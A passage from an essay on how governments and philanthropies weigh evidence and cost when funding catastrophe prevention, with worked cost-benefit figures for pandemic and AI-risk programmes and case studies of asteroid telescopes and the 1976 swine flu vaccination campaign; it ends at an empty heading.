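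"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

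The cost-benefit calculation has five steps:

1. The government spends up to $400 billion over ten years. The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.
2. The programme lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85% to 1.75%.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
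4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays the whole cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit shrinks to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test, with $1.60 of benefits for every dollar of costs. Before discounting, it costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below the $14.2 million the government will pay.

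Several of these assumptions are cautious. Replacing the $7 million with the current $14.2 million would alone raise the benefit to about $1.3 trillion and the ratio to 3.3. The calculation also leaves out the value of saving foreigners and preventing smaller disasters. Americans who are already alive would receive 80% of the years of life saved. Even at $7 million, their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone not yet born.

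Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation with a value of $100,000 per healthy life-year, which is also the value Coefficient Giving uses. The benefit comes to $412 billion, just above the cost. A government that valued life as Coefficient Giving does could therefore approve the programme, as long as it did not also demand a thousandfold return.

Some parts of government have much lower limits. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to buy, has long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy life-year. The $400 billion programme would be too expensive by that standard. Shulman and Thornley regard such thresholds as poorly justified and too low, but a health service with a fixed budget has to consider what else it could buy, much as a philanthropy does.

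### The same programme at a philanthropic price

A philanthropy that counts everyone equally would see a much larger benefit. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives (0.001 × 5 billion) instead of 181,500. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per death prevented.

At $80,000 per death prevented, the cost is still 20 times the $4,000 limit. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect than 0.1, which lowers the cost to $16,000 per death, still four times the limit. Better evidence wouldn't help, because this calculation already accepts their estimates in full.

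At a limit of $4,000 per death prevented, a $400 billion programme would fail even if it eliminated the risk entirely. It would have to prevent 100 million deaths, which would take a cut of two percentage points, and the total risk is only 1.85 points. At the itemised cost of $320 billion, the programme would have to remove about 86% of the risk.

Under Coefficient Giving's original benchmark, giving $1,000 in cash to people who live on $500 a year does as much good as adding one healthy life-year. If the $400 billion programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, it costs $2,000 per year of life, so the philanthropy would do more good by giving out cash. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, it costs $400 per year of life, which is better value than cash but worse value than mosquito nets.

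The answer can change if the funder counts people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten of these catastrophes would end humanity, and that a trillion more people would live if humanity survived. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 100 million future lives in expectation, as well as the five million present ones. The cost drops to about $3,800 per life, and the programme passes. If only one in 100 catastrophes would end humanity, the cost is about $27,000 per life and the programme fails. Philosophers also disagree about whether preventing someone from ever existing is as bad as letting a living person die.

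By 2019, Coefficient Giving had stopped using a single benchmark for all its giving, partly to take account of future generations, and it is now rapidly expanding its work on AI. The philanthropy that turns down the $400 billion programme here therefore represents donors who, unlike Coefficient Giving, apply the global health bar to catastrophes.

Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to count future people in this way. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to tax its citizens very heavily for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much the distant future is worth to them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

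### The $10 billion for AI

The AI part of the programme is small, and nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk. A break-even calculation shows how much it would have to:

break-even risk reduction = cost / (most the funder will pay per death × deaths it counts in a catastrophe)

| | US government, counting only Americans | Philanthropy at the global health bar, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
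| Most it will pay per death prevented | $14.2 million | $4,000 |
| Deaths that $10 billion must prevent | About 700 | 2.5 million |
| Deaths it counts in a catastrophe | 183 million | 5 billion |
| Break-even risk reduction | 0.0004 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

The government needs a reduction of about one in 260,000, and the philanthropy needs one in 2,000, which is about 130 times larger. The philanthropy would need a reduction 3,550 times larger if both counted the same people, but it counts about 27 times as many. These figures leave out discounting, which at 7% over ten years would roughly double both required reductions.

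Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade. If he is right, the government breaks even when $10 billion of research cuts that risk by one part in 2,700, while the philanthropy needs a cut of about a twentieth. An official could approve the research while believing that it has a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 4%, and it takes hardly any evidence to make that belief plausible. The economist Charles Jones, using a fuller model, also finds a case for large American spending on AI risk.

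A philanthropy with no evidence bar could still decline to fund the work after seeing the same research. The claim that the work would remove a twentieth of the risk is much bolder than the claim that it would remove one part in 2,700, so the staff would ask for more evidence. To an outsider, this would look like a stricter standard of proof.

Funders sometimes refuse a project for reasons other than price. GiveWell's evidence standards would keep AI safety research off its list of top charities even if the expected cost were $1 per life saved. But a philanthropy without those standards would still have to decide whether the research would save lives at a lower expected cost than mosquito nets.

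The two funders' disagreement about evidence can be roughly measured. In 2025 researchers from GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, most of which pay for well-studied health programmes. For Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more hits-based bets on policy and research, Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022 found a difference of only 27%. Coefficient Giving says it is hard to identify the causes because the researchers and the grants were different each time. A factor of three is large enough to decide many close cases between philanthropies, but it is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that comes from opportunity cost.

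### Can a value based on small risks price a catastrophe?

The Department of Transportation warns that its value of a statistical life applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death would probably pay about $2,840 to avoid a two in 10,000 chance. But nobody on an ordinary income could pay $1.42 million to avoid a one in ten chance. As the total becomes a large part of a person's income, the amount they will pay for each further reduction in risk has to fall.

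This isn't much of a problem for the $400 billion programme, which lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points over ten years. At $14.2 million per life, that reduction is worth about $7,800 per person, or $780 a year, while the programme costs about $1,200 per person for the whole decade.

Using the standard value is a serious problem for larger risk reductions, because it would exaggerate what the government should spend. By the same arithmetic, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth about $146,000 per person, or more than $58,000 a year for ten years for a family of four, which few families could pay.

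The wage studies also fit catastrophes poorly because they measure how much people dislike a small chance of dying at work while everyone they love survives. A global catastrophe would probably kill their families too. Shulman and Thornley think this justifies a higher value, and they point out that American and British officials have recommended giving more weight to preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They seem right that the value should be higher, but wage studies cannot be used to work out how much higher.

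### Where does the 0.1 come from?

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the least supported number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment, not a measurement or a model, and they say that a full defence would not fit in their chapter. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000 of these worlds, and they call that a low bar.

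One in 1,000 is the same as 0.1%, so the thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but gives no reason to believe it.

Comparing the effect with the total risk is more useful. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of the 1.85% starting risk, which sounds modest for $400 billion. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is 27%, which sounds large. Both percentages also depend on Ord's estimates of the danger. If the true ten-year risk were 0.2%, the programme would have to halve it to achieve a 0.1-point cut.

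The government can tolerate some error in the assumed effect. With a value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, the programme breaks even if its effect is about 0.06 percentage points. With $14.2 million per life, it breaks even at 0.03 percentage points. If the effect were a tenth of what is assumed, the programme would not break even in either case.

They have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, based on how often smaller pandemics have occurred rather than a guess about how often a disaster might kill five billion people. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. However, one event per century is a very short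 record, and the fall from 1% to 0.8% is still a guess. Shulman and Thornley think it is easily achievable, but nobody has shown that better laboratories, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would prevent one pandemic in five.

Putting everything in one package can also hide a bad purchase. Suppose the $10 billion for AI accounts for half of the 0.1 points and the other $390 billion accounts for the rest. Each half is worth $323 billion on the paper's conservative assumptions. The AI work would be worth about 32 times its cost and everything else would lose $67 billion, yet the package would pass a cost-benefit test. A government should therefore estimate the effect of each part separately, even though those estimates would be just as uncertain.

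### Is $1.60 for every dollar enough?

A policy adviser who has worked in the British government objected to Shulman and Thornley that officials do not fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs. Government projects often go wrong, running them costs money that the analysis may leave out, and the public would rather keep its cash than receive a benefit only slightly larger. The adviser suggested that a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 to 1 is a reasonable minimum and 5 to 1 makes a good case, and cited an average of about 8 to 1 for public health programmes.

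This argument applies opportunity cost to governments. If a health department can get $8 of benefits per dollar elsewhere, it should not accept $1.60.

Thornley replied that the 1.6 ratio was deliberately conservative, meant to see how cautious the assumptions could be while the programme still passed. On more reasonable assumptions, Thornley and Shulman think the ratio is above 5 and perhaps above 10. Thornley agreed that if officials want much more than 1 to 1, the less conservative estimates deserve more emphasis. The published chapter includes them. One version, with a 3% discount rate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, has a ratio above 20.

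Most of that improvement comes from the larger cut in risk, the number supported by the least evidence. If the cut stays at 0.1 points and only the discount rate and the value of life change, both to figures that American agencies have already accepted, the ratio is about 4 to 1. That meets the adviser's minimum of 3 to 1, but it falls short of 5 to 1 and of the ratio for the average public health programme.

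If the US government required $8 of benefits per dollar, the $10 billion of AI work would have to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points instead of 0.0004. The philanthropy would still require an effect about 16 times larger than that.

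## Do the duty to protect and the power to tax explain why governments act on weaker evidence?

A state has a duty to protect its people and can tax them to pay for that protection, while a foundation has neither the duty nor the power. These differences explain a lot about who pays and how much, but much less about how strong the evidence must be, including why governments pay for protection that no trial has tested.

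### Protection as a duty

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for the duty in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people accept a ruler, and give up the right to defend themselves however they like, so that the ruler will keep them safe. Hobbes thought their duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect them. Modern governments also forbid many of the ways people could protect themselves. Private citizens may not raise an army or quarantine their neighbours, so these jobs go undone unless the government does them.

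Most people judge charity differently, and don't think a donor who buys mosquito nets for children in Uganda has wronged the children in Malawi who went without. The philosopher Peter Singer partly disagrees. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argues that people in rich countries must prevent deaths when they can do so with little sacrifice. But even a donor who accepts his argument can look for the people who are cheapest to save, while a government can't stop protecting its own citizens because foreigners cost less to save.

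The duty to protect could affect how much evidence each funder needs. A government that has to act on a threat must choose among the available measures, even if the evidence for all of them is poor, while a donor can reject them all and fund something with stronger evidence, such as bed nets.

### What the courts require

In Europe, people can sue a state for failing in part of this duty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and judges have interpreted it as requiring states to take reasonable steps against some dangers as well as to refrain from killing.

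In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), the European Court of Human Rights heard a case about a rubbish tip next to a slum in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts warned that the tip had no protection against a methane explosion. The city council did not install any, and it opposed a local mayor who asked the courts to close the site. The methane exploded in April 1993, and nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives died. The judges found that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials "knew or ought to have known" about a real and immediate risk.

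Turkey argued that the experts' report was disputed and that nobody could relocate a slum and a rubbish tip overnight. The judges agreed that they should not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a government, which has to set priorities. But they thought the city could have afforded a system to extract the gas.

Budayeva v. Russia (2008) concerned a mudslide that killed eight people in Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, in July 2000. A mudslide the year before had damaged the town's protective dam. Officials were then warned four times, the last time 11 days before the disaster, to repair the dam or at least post observers in the mountains who could raise the alarm. They did neither, and the government funded new defences only afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more leeway with natural hazards than with man-made ones, but it still found against Russia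 because the danger was clearly identifiable and mudslides hit the town regularly.

In both cases the evidence of the danger was strong, but the judges asked for much less evidence about the remedy. In the Turkish case, they required only that extracting the gas "could have been an effective measure". They did not require an estimate of how many lives it would have saved, or an experimental trial.

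When a danger is obvious and a standard remedy is affordable, European judges do not let a government wait for proof that the remedy works. Few global catastrophes meet those conditions. An asteroid that might strike in the next 20,000 years is not an immediate risk, and engineered pandemics do not recur regularly in one place.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), which found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with waste that criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned in Campania. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website about constitutional law, the judges thought Italy's duty to act went back to the 1990s, before the evidence of the health risks was well established. The people suing did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. But as Strasbourg Observers explains,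 the risk had to be "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable".

This is the best legal support for the idea that a duty lets governments act on weaker evidence, but it has limits because nobody doubted that the waste was there. The uncertainty was about how badly it harmed people's health. A government worried about a hypothetical pathogen knows much less.

American constitutional law is very different. In January 1982 officials in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, learned that a small boy named Joshua DeShaney might be a victim of abuse. They received several more reports but left him with his father, who eventually beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county had no constitutional duty to protect him. EBSCO's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* summarises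 the majority's reasoning that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what a state may do to people but does not require it to act on their behalf.

Constitutional duties do not seem to explain spending on protection. If they did, we would expect European governments to spend more freely than the American government on threats they understand poorly. But the United States spends a larger share of its income on defence than most European countries do, and it is building a space telescope to find dangerous asteroids. American politicians may still feel a moral duty to protect people, and Congress can create legal duties. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. A legal duty does not guarantee funding, however, and by April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of these objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's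 Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

### Does a duty change the proof or the price?

Governments have a duty to try to protect people from catastrophes, and philanthropies may not, but that duty does not make an untested measure any more likely to work.

A duty to protect can make failure worse. Suppose a flood barrier costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if it worked. A funder that compares only costs and benefits should build it if it has more than a 10% chance of working. A government might consider failing its own citizens twice as bad as an ordinary loss of the same size. It would then value the benefit at $200 million and need only a 5% chance.

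The government in this example looks as though it has lower standards of proof, but the duty has only lowered its funding bar.

The duty to protect also doesn't determine how much a government should spend on any one threat, because it covers floods, epidemics, invasions and asteroids, which all draw on the same budget. The duty can even raise the standard of proof, because a government that owes its citizens protection should be especially careful not to injure them itself. That was a good reason for regulators to wait for the trial of Moderna's vaccine.

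The duty to protect probably does have some effect on the evidence governments accept. Unlike GiveWell, which can drop a whole field if the evidence is weak, a defence ministry has to fund defence. It will therefore pay for some things with weak evidence behind them, because its field offers no better-supported options.

### When nobody knows the odds

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has a different argument for acting without proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he criticized broad versions of the precautionary principle, which says governments should act against possible harms before scientists are certain about them, but he defended a narrow version in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). Sunstein thinks officials should usually compare expected costs and benefits when they can estimate the probabilities. When they can't, and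 the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, he thinks it can be reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Here is a simple case with invented figures:

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Lose $10 trillion | Lose nothing |
| Buy a safeguard that works | Lose $10 billion | Lose $10 billion |

The worst result of doing nothing is a loss of $10 trillion, and the worst result of buying the safeguard is a loss of $10 billion. Maximin therefore favours the safeguard, and officials who follow this rule do not need evidence about how likely the threat is.

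The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to turn down a wonderful one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way. Defenders reply that maximin is only for special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would use it where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Harsanyi's example doesn't meet these conditions, because the odds of a crash are well known and the traveller would gain a lot from the new job.

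A bigger problem for catastrophe prevention is that the table assumes the safeguard works. If it might fail, the worst result of buying it is the catastrophe plus the wasted money, a total loss of $10.01 trillion. The worst result of doing nothing is a loss of $10 trillion, so a strict follower of maximin would now do nothing. This is an absurd reason to refuse a safeguard that has a good chance of working, but the only way to avoid it is to ask how good that chance is, which brings probabilities back in. Maximin can therefore make up for missing evidence about a danger but not about a remedy, and evidence about the remedy is usually what advocates of catastrophe prevention lack.

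Precautions carry risks of their own. The American vaccination campaign of 1976 against swine flu made some people ill, and the pandemic it was meant to stop never came. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. If acting and not acting could both end in catastrophe, maximin is not much help. Sunstein made the same complaint about broad precautionary principles, which forbid every option when there are risks on all sides. This objection is weak for a telescope, because its main downside is the cost.

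Sunstein writes about governments, but a foundation with $10 billion could apply the maximin rule to the same table. American officials don't normally use maximin either, since the White House budget office asks them for expected values. Sunstein gives governments a reason to act when nobody knows the odds, but he does not explain why they would do so more often than donors.

### Who pays for a public good?

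The power to tax matters most for public goods, such as a telescope that would warn everyone of an asteroid. NEO Surveyor, NASA's asteroid telescope, will cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly $5 for each American. If each American thought the protection was worth $20, together they would value it at $6.6 billion, about four times its cost.

Now suppose NASA asks for donations instead of using taxes. Someone who gives $5 pays for about one 320-millionth of the telescope and gets extra protection worth far less than a cent. The donor will be protected anyway if enough other people give, and the $5 probably achieves nothing if they don't. Economists call leaving others to pay for something you will benefit from free riding. If everyone does it, the telescope isn't built, even though they all wanted it. A tax solves the problem by making everyone pay.

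In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. It should keep adding more until:

b₁(G) + b₂(G) + … + bₙ(G) = c(G)

Here G is the amount of the good, bᵢ(G) is the most that person i would pay for one more unit, and c(G) is the cost of that unit. Only one person can eat each loaf of an ordinary good such as bread, so each buyer compares the price with the value to themselves. Everyone benefits from the same telescope, so the values have to be added together.

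The same condition applies to countries. Suppose each telescope costs $100 million, and three countries would pay the following amounts for each additional one, in millions of dollars:

| Telescope | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 60 | 30 | 210 |
| Second | 70 | 40 | 20 | 130 |
| Third | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

Samuelson's condition implies that they should build three. But Country A will build one by itself and then stop, because a second is worth only $70 million to it. Countries B and C will build none. Each government can tax its own people, but nobody can tax all three countries, so governments free ride on each other much as individuals do.

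The severity of this problem depends on the type of public good. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes between global public goods that one country can supply alone and those that depend on the country that does least. Asteroid defence is in the first group, because one rich country can find and deflect an asteroid for everybody, and may do so if it has enough to lose. The United States is paying for NEO Surveyor with no international partners, although it has only about 4% of the world's people. Disease eradication is in the second group, because one country that lets the virus circulate can undo the work of all the others.

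These arguments have little to do with how much proof a government needs. Samuelson's condition starts from what people would pay, which already depends on how likely they think the telescope is to work. If they halve their estimate of that chance, they will pay about half as much, and the government should build fewer telescopes. Taxation could even be a reason for stricter standards because, unlike a donor, a government that backs a useless project wastes money that people had no choice about giving.

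Taxes make it easier for governments to gamble. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that when a government spreads a risky investment over enough taxpayers, each person has so little at stake that the government can judge the project by its expected value alone. If NEO Surveyor fails, each American loses about $5. A donor who had given a tenth of their fortune would mind much more. But a large foundation with hundreds of grants can also afford to lose some of them, and hits-based funders are proud of doing so. A funder that can absorb a loss may also still not know how likely that loss is.

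### Sentinel and NEO Surveyor

Donors and taxpayers have each had the chance to fund an infrared space telescope that searches for asteroids. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a California non-profit led by former astronauts, announced plans to build one, called Sentinel, with private money. SpaceNews reports that the foundation compared its campaign to raising money for a museum or a university building.

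| | Sentinel | NEO Surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors | American taxpayers |
| Estimated cost | $450 million | $1.6 billion |
| Goal for objects over 140 metres | Find 90% of those near Earth | Find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous ones in 5 years, and 90% in 12 |
| Originally planned launch | December 2016 | 2026 |
| Position in late 2026 | Never built | Under construction, with launch due by June 2028 |

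B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. At the 2013 rate, raising $450 million would have taken about 280 years even if the foundation had saved every dollar, but it spent more than $1.5 million in 2013 on salaries, consultants and other expenses.

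NASA had agreed to give Sentinel technical advice and help with communications after launch. This support was worth about $30 million, and neither side paid the other. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists the agreement's milestones, the first of which was a construction contract in November 2012. B612 missed that milestone and the design reviews that were supposed to follow. NASA ended the agreement in August 2015, saying it could no longer afford to reserve funds for the project.

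NASA then took more than a decade to get its own telescope close to launch. A team at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed one called NEOCam in 2006 and again in 2010. The team produced another study in 2016, and the project became NEO Surveyor in 2020. That December, NASA postponed the next stage of development for budget reasons. Writing for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for the mission, Dreier (2020) complained in *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* that it had already spent over five years in the earliest stage of design.

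The shortages continued in the 2023 financial year, when NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million and gave it $90 million. NASA's Office of Inspector General blames funding constraints for raising the estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying the launch from 2026 to 2028. It also found that planetary defence is at a disadvantage for funding inside NASA because it competes with missions driven by scientific curiosity. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant was overseeing the whole planetary defence office with help from a contractor.

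In July 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that NEO Surveyor was still within its budget of $1,595.1 million and on schedule for its June 2028 deadline. But the project had little money in reserve, its detectors had needed extra tests and a replacement, and a new test chamber was late. In October NASA announced that the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) describes technicians inspecting it in a clean room at BAE Systems.

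Taxes eventually paid for a telescope when donations didn't. But even if the telescope meets its current deadline, it will launch about 23 years after Congress set the target in 2005, and eight years after NASA was supposed to have finished the search. We would expect both the funding and the delay from the table of three countries, where the country with the most to lose pays for the telescope alone and is slow to do so.

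### Why did donors hold back?

Free riding, the textbook answer, is probably right for ordinary people but less convincing for large philanthropists. Someone who pays for mosquito nets in the Congo gets no protection from them, so the lack of a personal return seems unlikely to deter them from funding a telescope. A donor who cares about everyone equally already adds up everyone's benefits, as Samuelson recommends. Rich donors have also paid for big telescopes. In 1985 the W. M. Keck Foundation gave $70 million for one in Hawaii, and the discoveries made with it are a public good too.

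Donors may have doubted that Sentinel would work. It missed all its milestones, but largely because B612 had no money, so the missed milestones are poor evidence that the design was bad. The eventual cost of NEO Surveyor suggests that $450 million was optimistic for Sentinel, although the missions are not identical and delays pushed up NASA's bill. Ball Aerospace, an experienced contractor, was B612's partner on Sentinel and was also going to build NEOCam. BAE Systems has since bought Ball and is building NEO Surveyor. In Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, the planetary scientist Richard Binzel praised the Sentinel team but thought the problem was so large that it needed a space agency.

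Donors may also have expected NASA to pay in the end, since Congress had already ordered it to find the asteroids. A gift of $450 million would then have bought an earlier telescope instead of an extra one. In 2015 B612 thought it could launch by late 2019 if the money came soon, so the gift would have put a telescope in space less than nine years sooner. That would be a sensible reason not to give, but there is no direct evidence that donors thought this way.

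There is better evidence that NASA was waiting for donors. Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, told Scientific American that B612's promise of a free telescope, Sentinel, had stopped NASA from investing in its own. Sykes had an interest in saying so, since his team wanted the money. Sentinel also can't be the whole explanation, because NASA had already passed over NEOCam twice before B612 announced it.

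Donors also faced the risk that the telescope would never be finished. If B612 had raised $150 million, about a third of the cost, and then stalled, their money would have produced no usable telescope. Even donors willing to pay a fair share would want to know that the rest was coming, and after two years of raising less than 6% of what it needed, B612 could not offer much reassurance. Unlike free riders, these donors are willing to pay but fear that others won't. Fundraisers can reduce the problem by promising refunds if they miss their target. A government with an annual budget can avoid most of it, though NEO Surveyor's history suggests not all.

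Finally, Sentinel may have cost too much per life saved. Asteroids at least 140 metres across hit Earth about once every 20,000 years, so the chance of a strike in the next century is about 0.5%. Astronomers have yet to find about 55% of these asteroids. Suppose an average strike would kill 100,000 people (an invented figure) and a warning would save them all. Finding every missing asteroid would then save about 275 lives in expectation over the century (0.005 × 0.55 × 100,000), at a cost per life of $1.6 million for Sentinel and $5.8 million for NEO Surveyor.

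A philanthropy with a limit of $4,000 per life would have turned Sentinel down even with perfect evidence. NEO Surveyor meets the American government's limit of $14.2 million per life if the government counts everyone in the world. If it counts only Americans, the telescope costs about $140 million per life and fails, before adding the property damage it could prevent and the value of finding smaller asteroids. On these figures, neither a strict philanthropy nor a government using a narrow cost-benefit analysis would have paid for NEO Surveyor.

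Nobody has published interviews with the people who declined to give, so it is impossible to say how much each of these reasons mattered. The fear that B612 would never raise the rest of the money seems the most likely to have put off large donors. The price alone would have put off any who compared the project with funding mosquito nets.

None of these explanations requires donors to have wanted stronger evidence than NASA did. Both had the same good evidence that infrared telescopes find asteroids, and NASA had already been using an older space telescope to look for them. If anything, NASA asked for more proof, since NEO Surveyor had to pass a series of formal reviews, including one in February 2025 in which an independent board checked that the design met every technical requirement. The reviews assessed whether the telescope would find asteroids. NASA did not have to prove that finding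 them was worth $1.6 billion, because Congress had already told the agency to do it.

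## Do voters make governments demand less evidence?

Elections could make governments either more or less willing to pay for unproven protection. Officials who fear blame for a disaster may act before anyone has shown that the danger is real. But voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen, so officials who prevent one may get no credit. There is evidence for both effects. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu that never spread widely. Yet even after COVID-19 had shown the danger of pandemics, Congress did not pass a large plan to prepare for the next one.

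### When doing nothing looks worse

An official facing an uncertain threat can ignore a real one or spend money on a false one. Suppose the official expects an amount of blame B for ignoring a real threat and C for a programme that turns out to be unnecessary. If p is the probability that the threat is real, an official who cares only about blame will act when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B equals C, the official acts only when the probability of the threat is above 50%. If B is 19 times C, that threshold falls to 5%.

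Acting on a 5% chance of catastrophe may be sensible, because a catastrophe can easily do 19 times as much harm as a wasted programme. Blame avoidance and cost-benefit analysis differ more over which remedies to fund than over how likely a catastrophe must be before governments act. Voters may forgive an official who tried something useless more readily than one who did nothing, so a measure that probably won't work can still be worth funding for political cover.

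### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. Thirteen soldiers fell seriously ill with a swine flu virus and one died. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230 people on the base, so it could pass from person to person. It also resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. But nobody found it spreading anywhere else.

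*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with the people involved. Experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but did not give President Ford a number. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo recommending vaccination for everyone, arguing that the government could tolerate wasted money better than needless deaths. Ford's staff thought the memo would leak if they rejected it. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, a claim that went well beyond the evidence.

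Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that any probability above zero was enough to justify acting if the government could do something about it. Officials could not face voters after a pandemic, he said, and explain that they had saved the money because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

Ford announced the programme on 24 March, in an election year, and by 15 April Congress had approved $135 million for it. Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and in August Congress made the government liable for injuries instead. Vaccinations began in October. More than 40 million people in a population of about 200 million got the vaccine, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg.

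Some people who received the swine flu vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Government researchers later counted 532 recently vaccinated people with the syndrome, 32 of whom died. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and the swine flu never came back.

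If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill a million Americans, and vaccinating everyone would have saved half of them, the programme would have saved 10,000 lives in expectation. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and about 120 deaths if 6% of the patients died. On these figures, vaccination was worthwhile even with the side effect. Even if the pandemic would have killed only 100,000 Americans, about as many as died in the 1968 pandemic, vaccination would still have saved 1,000 lives in expectation.

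The case for vaccinating immediately weakened as the year went on. By October the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, so a pandemic was much less likely than it had seemed in March. The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could give the injections. That worry was reasonable in March but weaker after months without a case.

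Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for being too confident in theories based on little evidence, and for deciding more than they had to at the start. Officials needed to order the vaccine quickly, but they did not need to promise in March that everyone would receive it. The GAO recommended in 1977 that health officials with very little data should set points at which to formally reconsider a programme. Sencer replied that they had done this in 1976, though not formally, and Neustadt and Fineberg thought he had some justification. Officials had reviewed the programme in June, after the first field trials of the vaccine, and in July.

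Officials can also be blamed for acting. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his job in February 1977. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) describes Ford and his advisers as caught between neglecting their duty and giving people an unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. Fear of blame helped start the programme on weak evidence that a pandemic was coming, but when no pandemic appeared, the side effects made it hard to defend.

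### What voters reward

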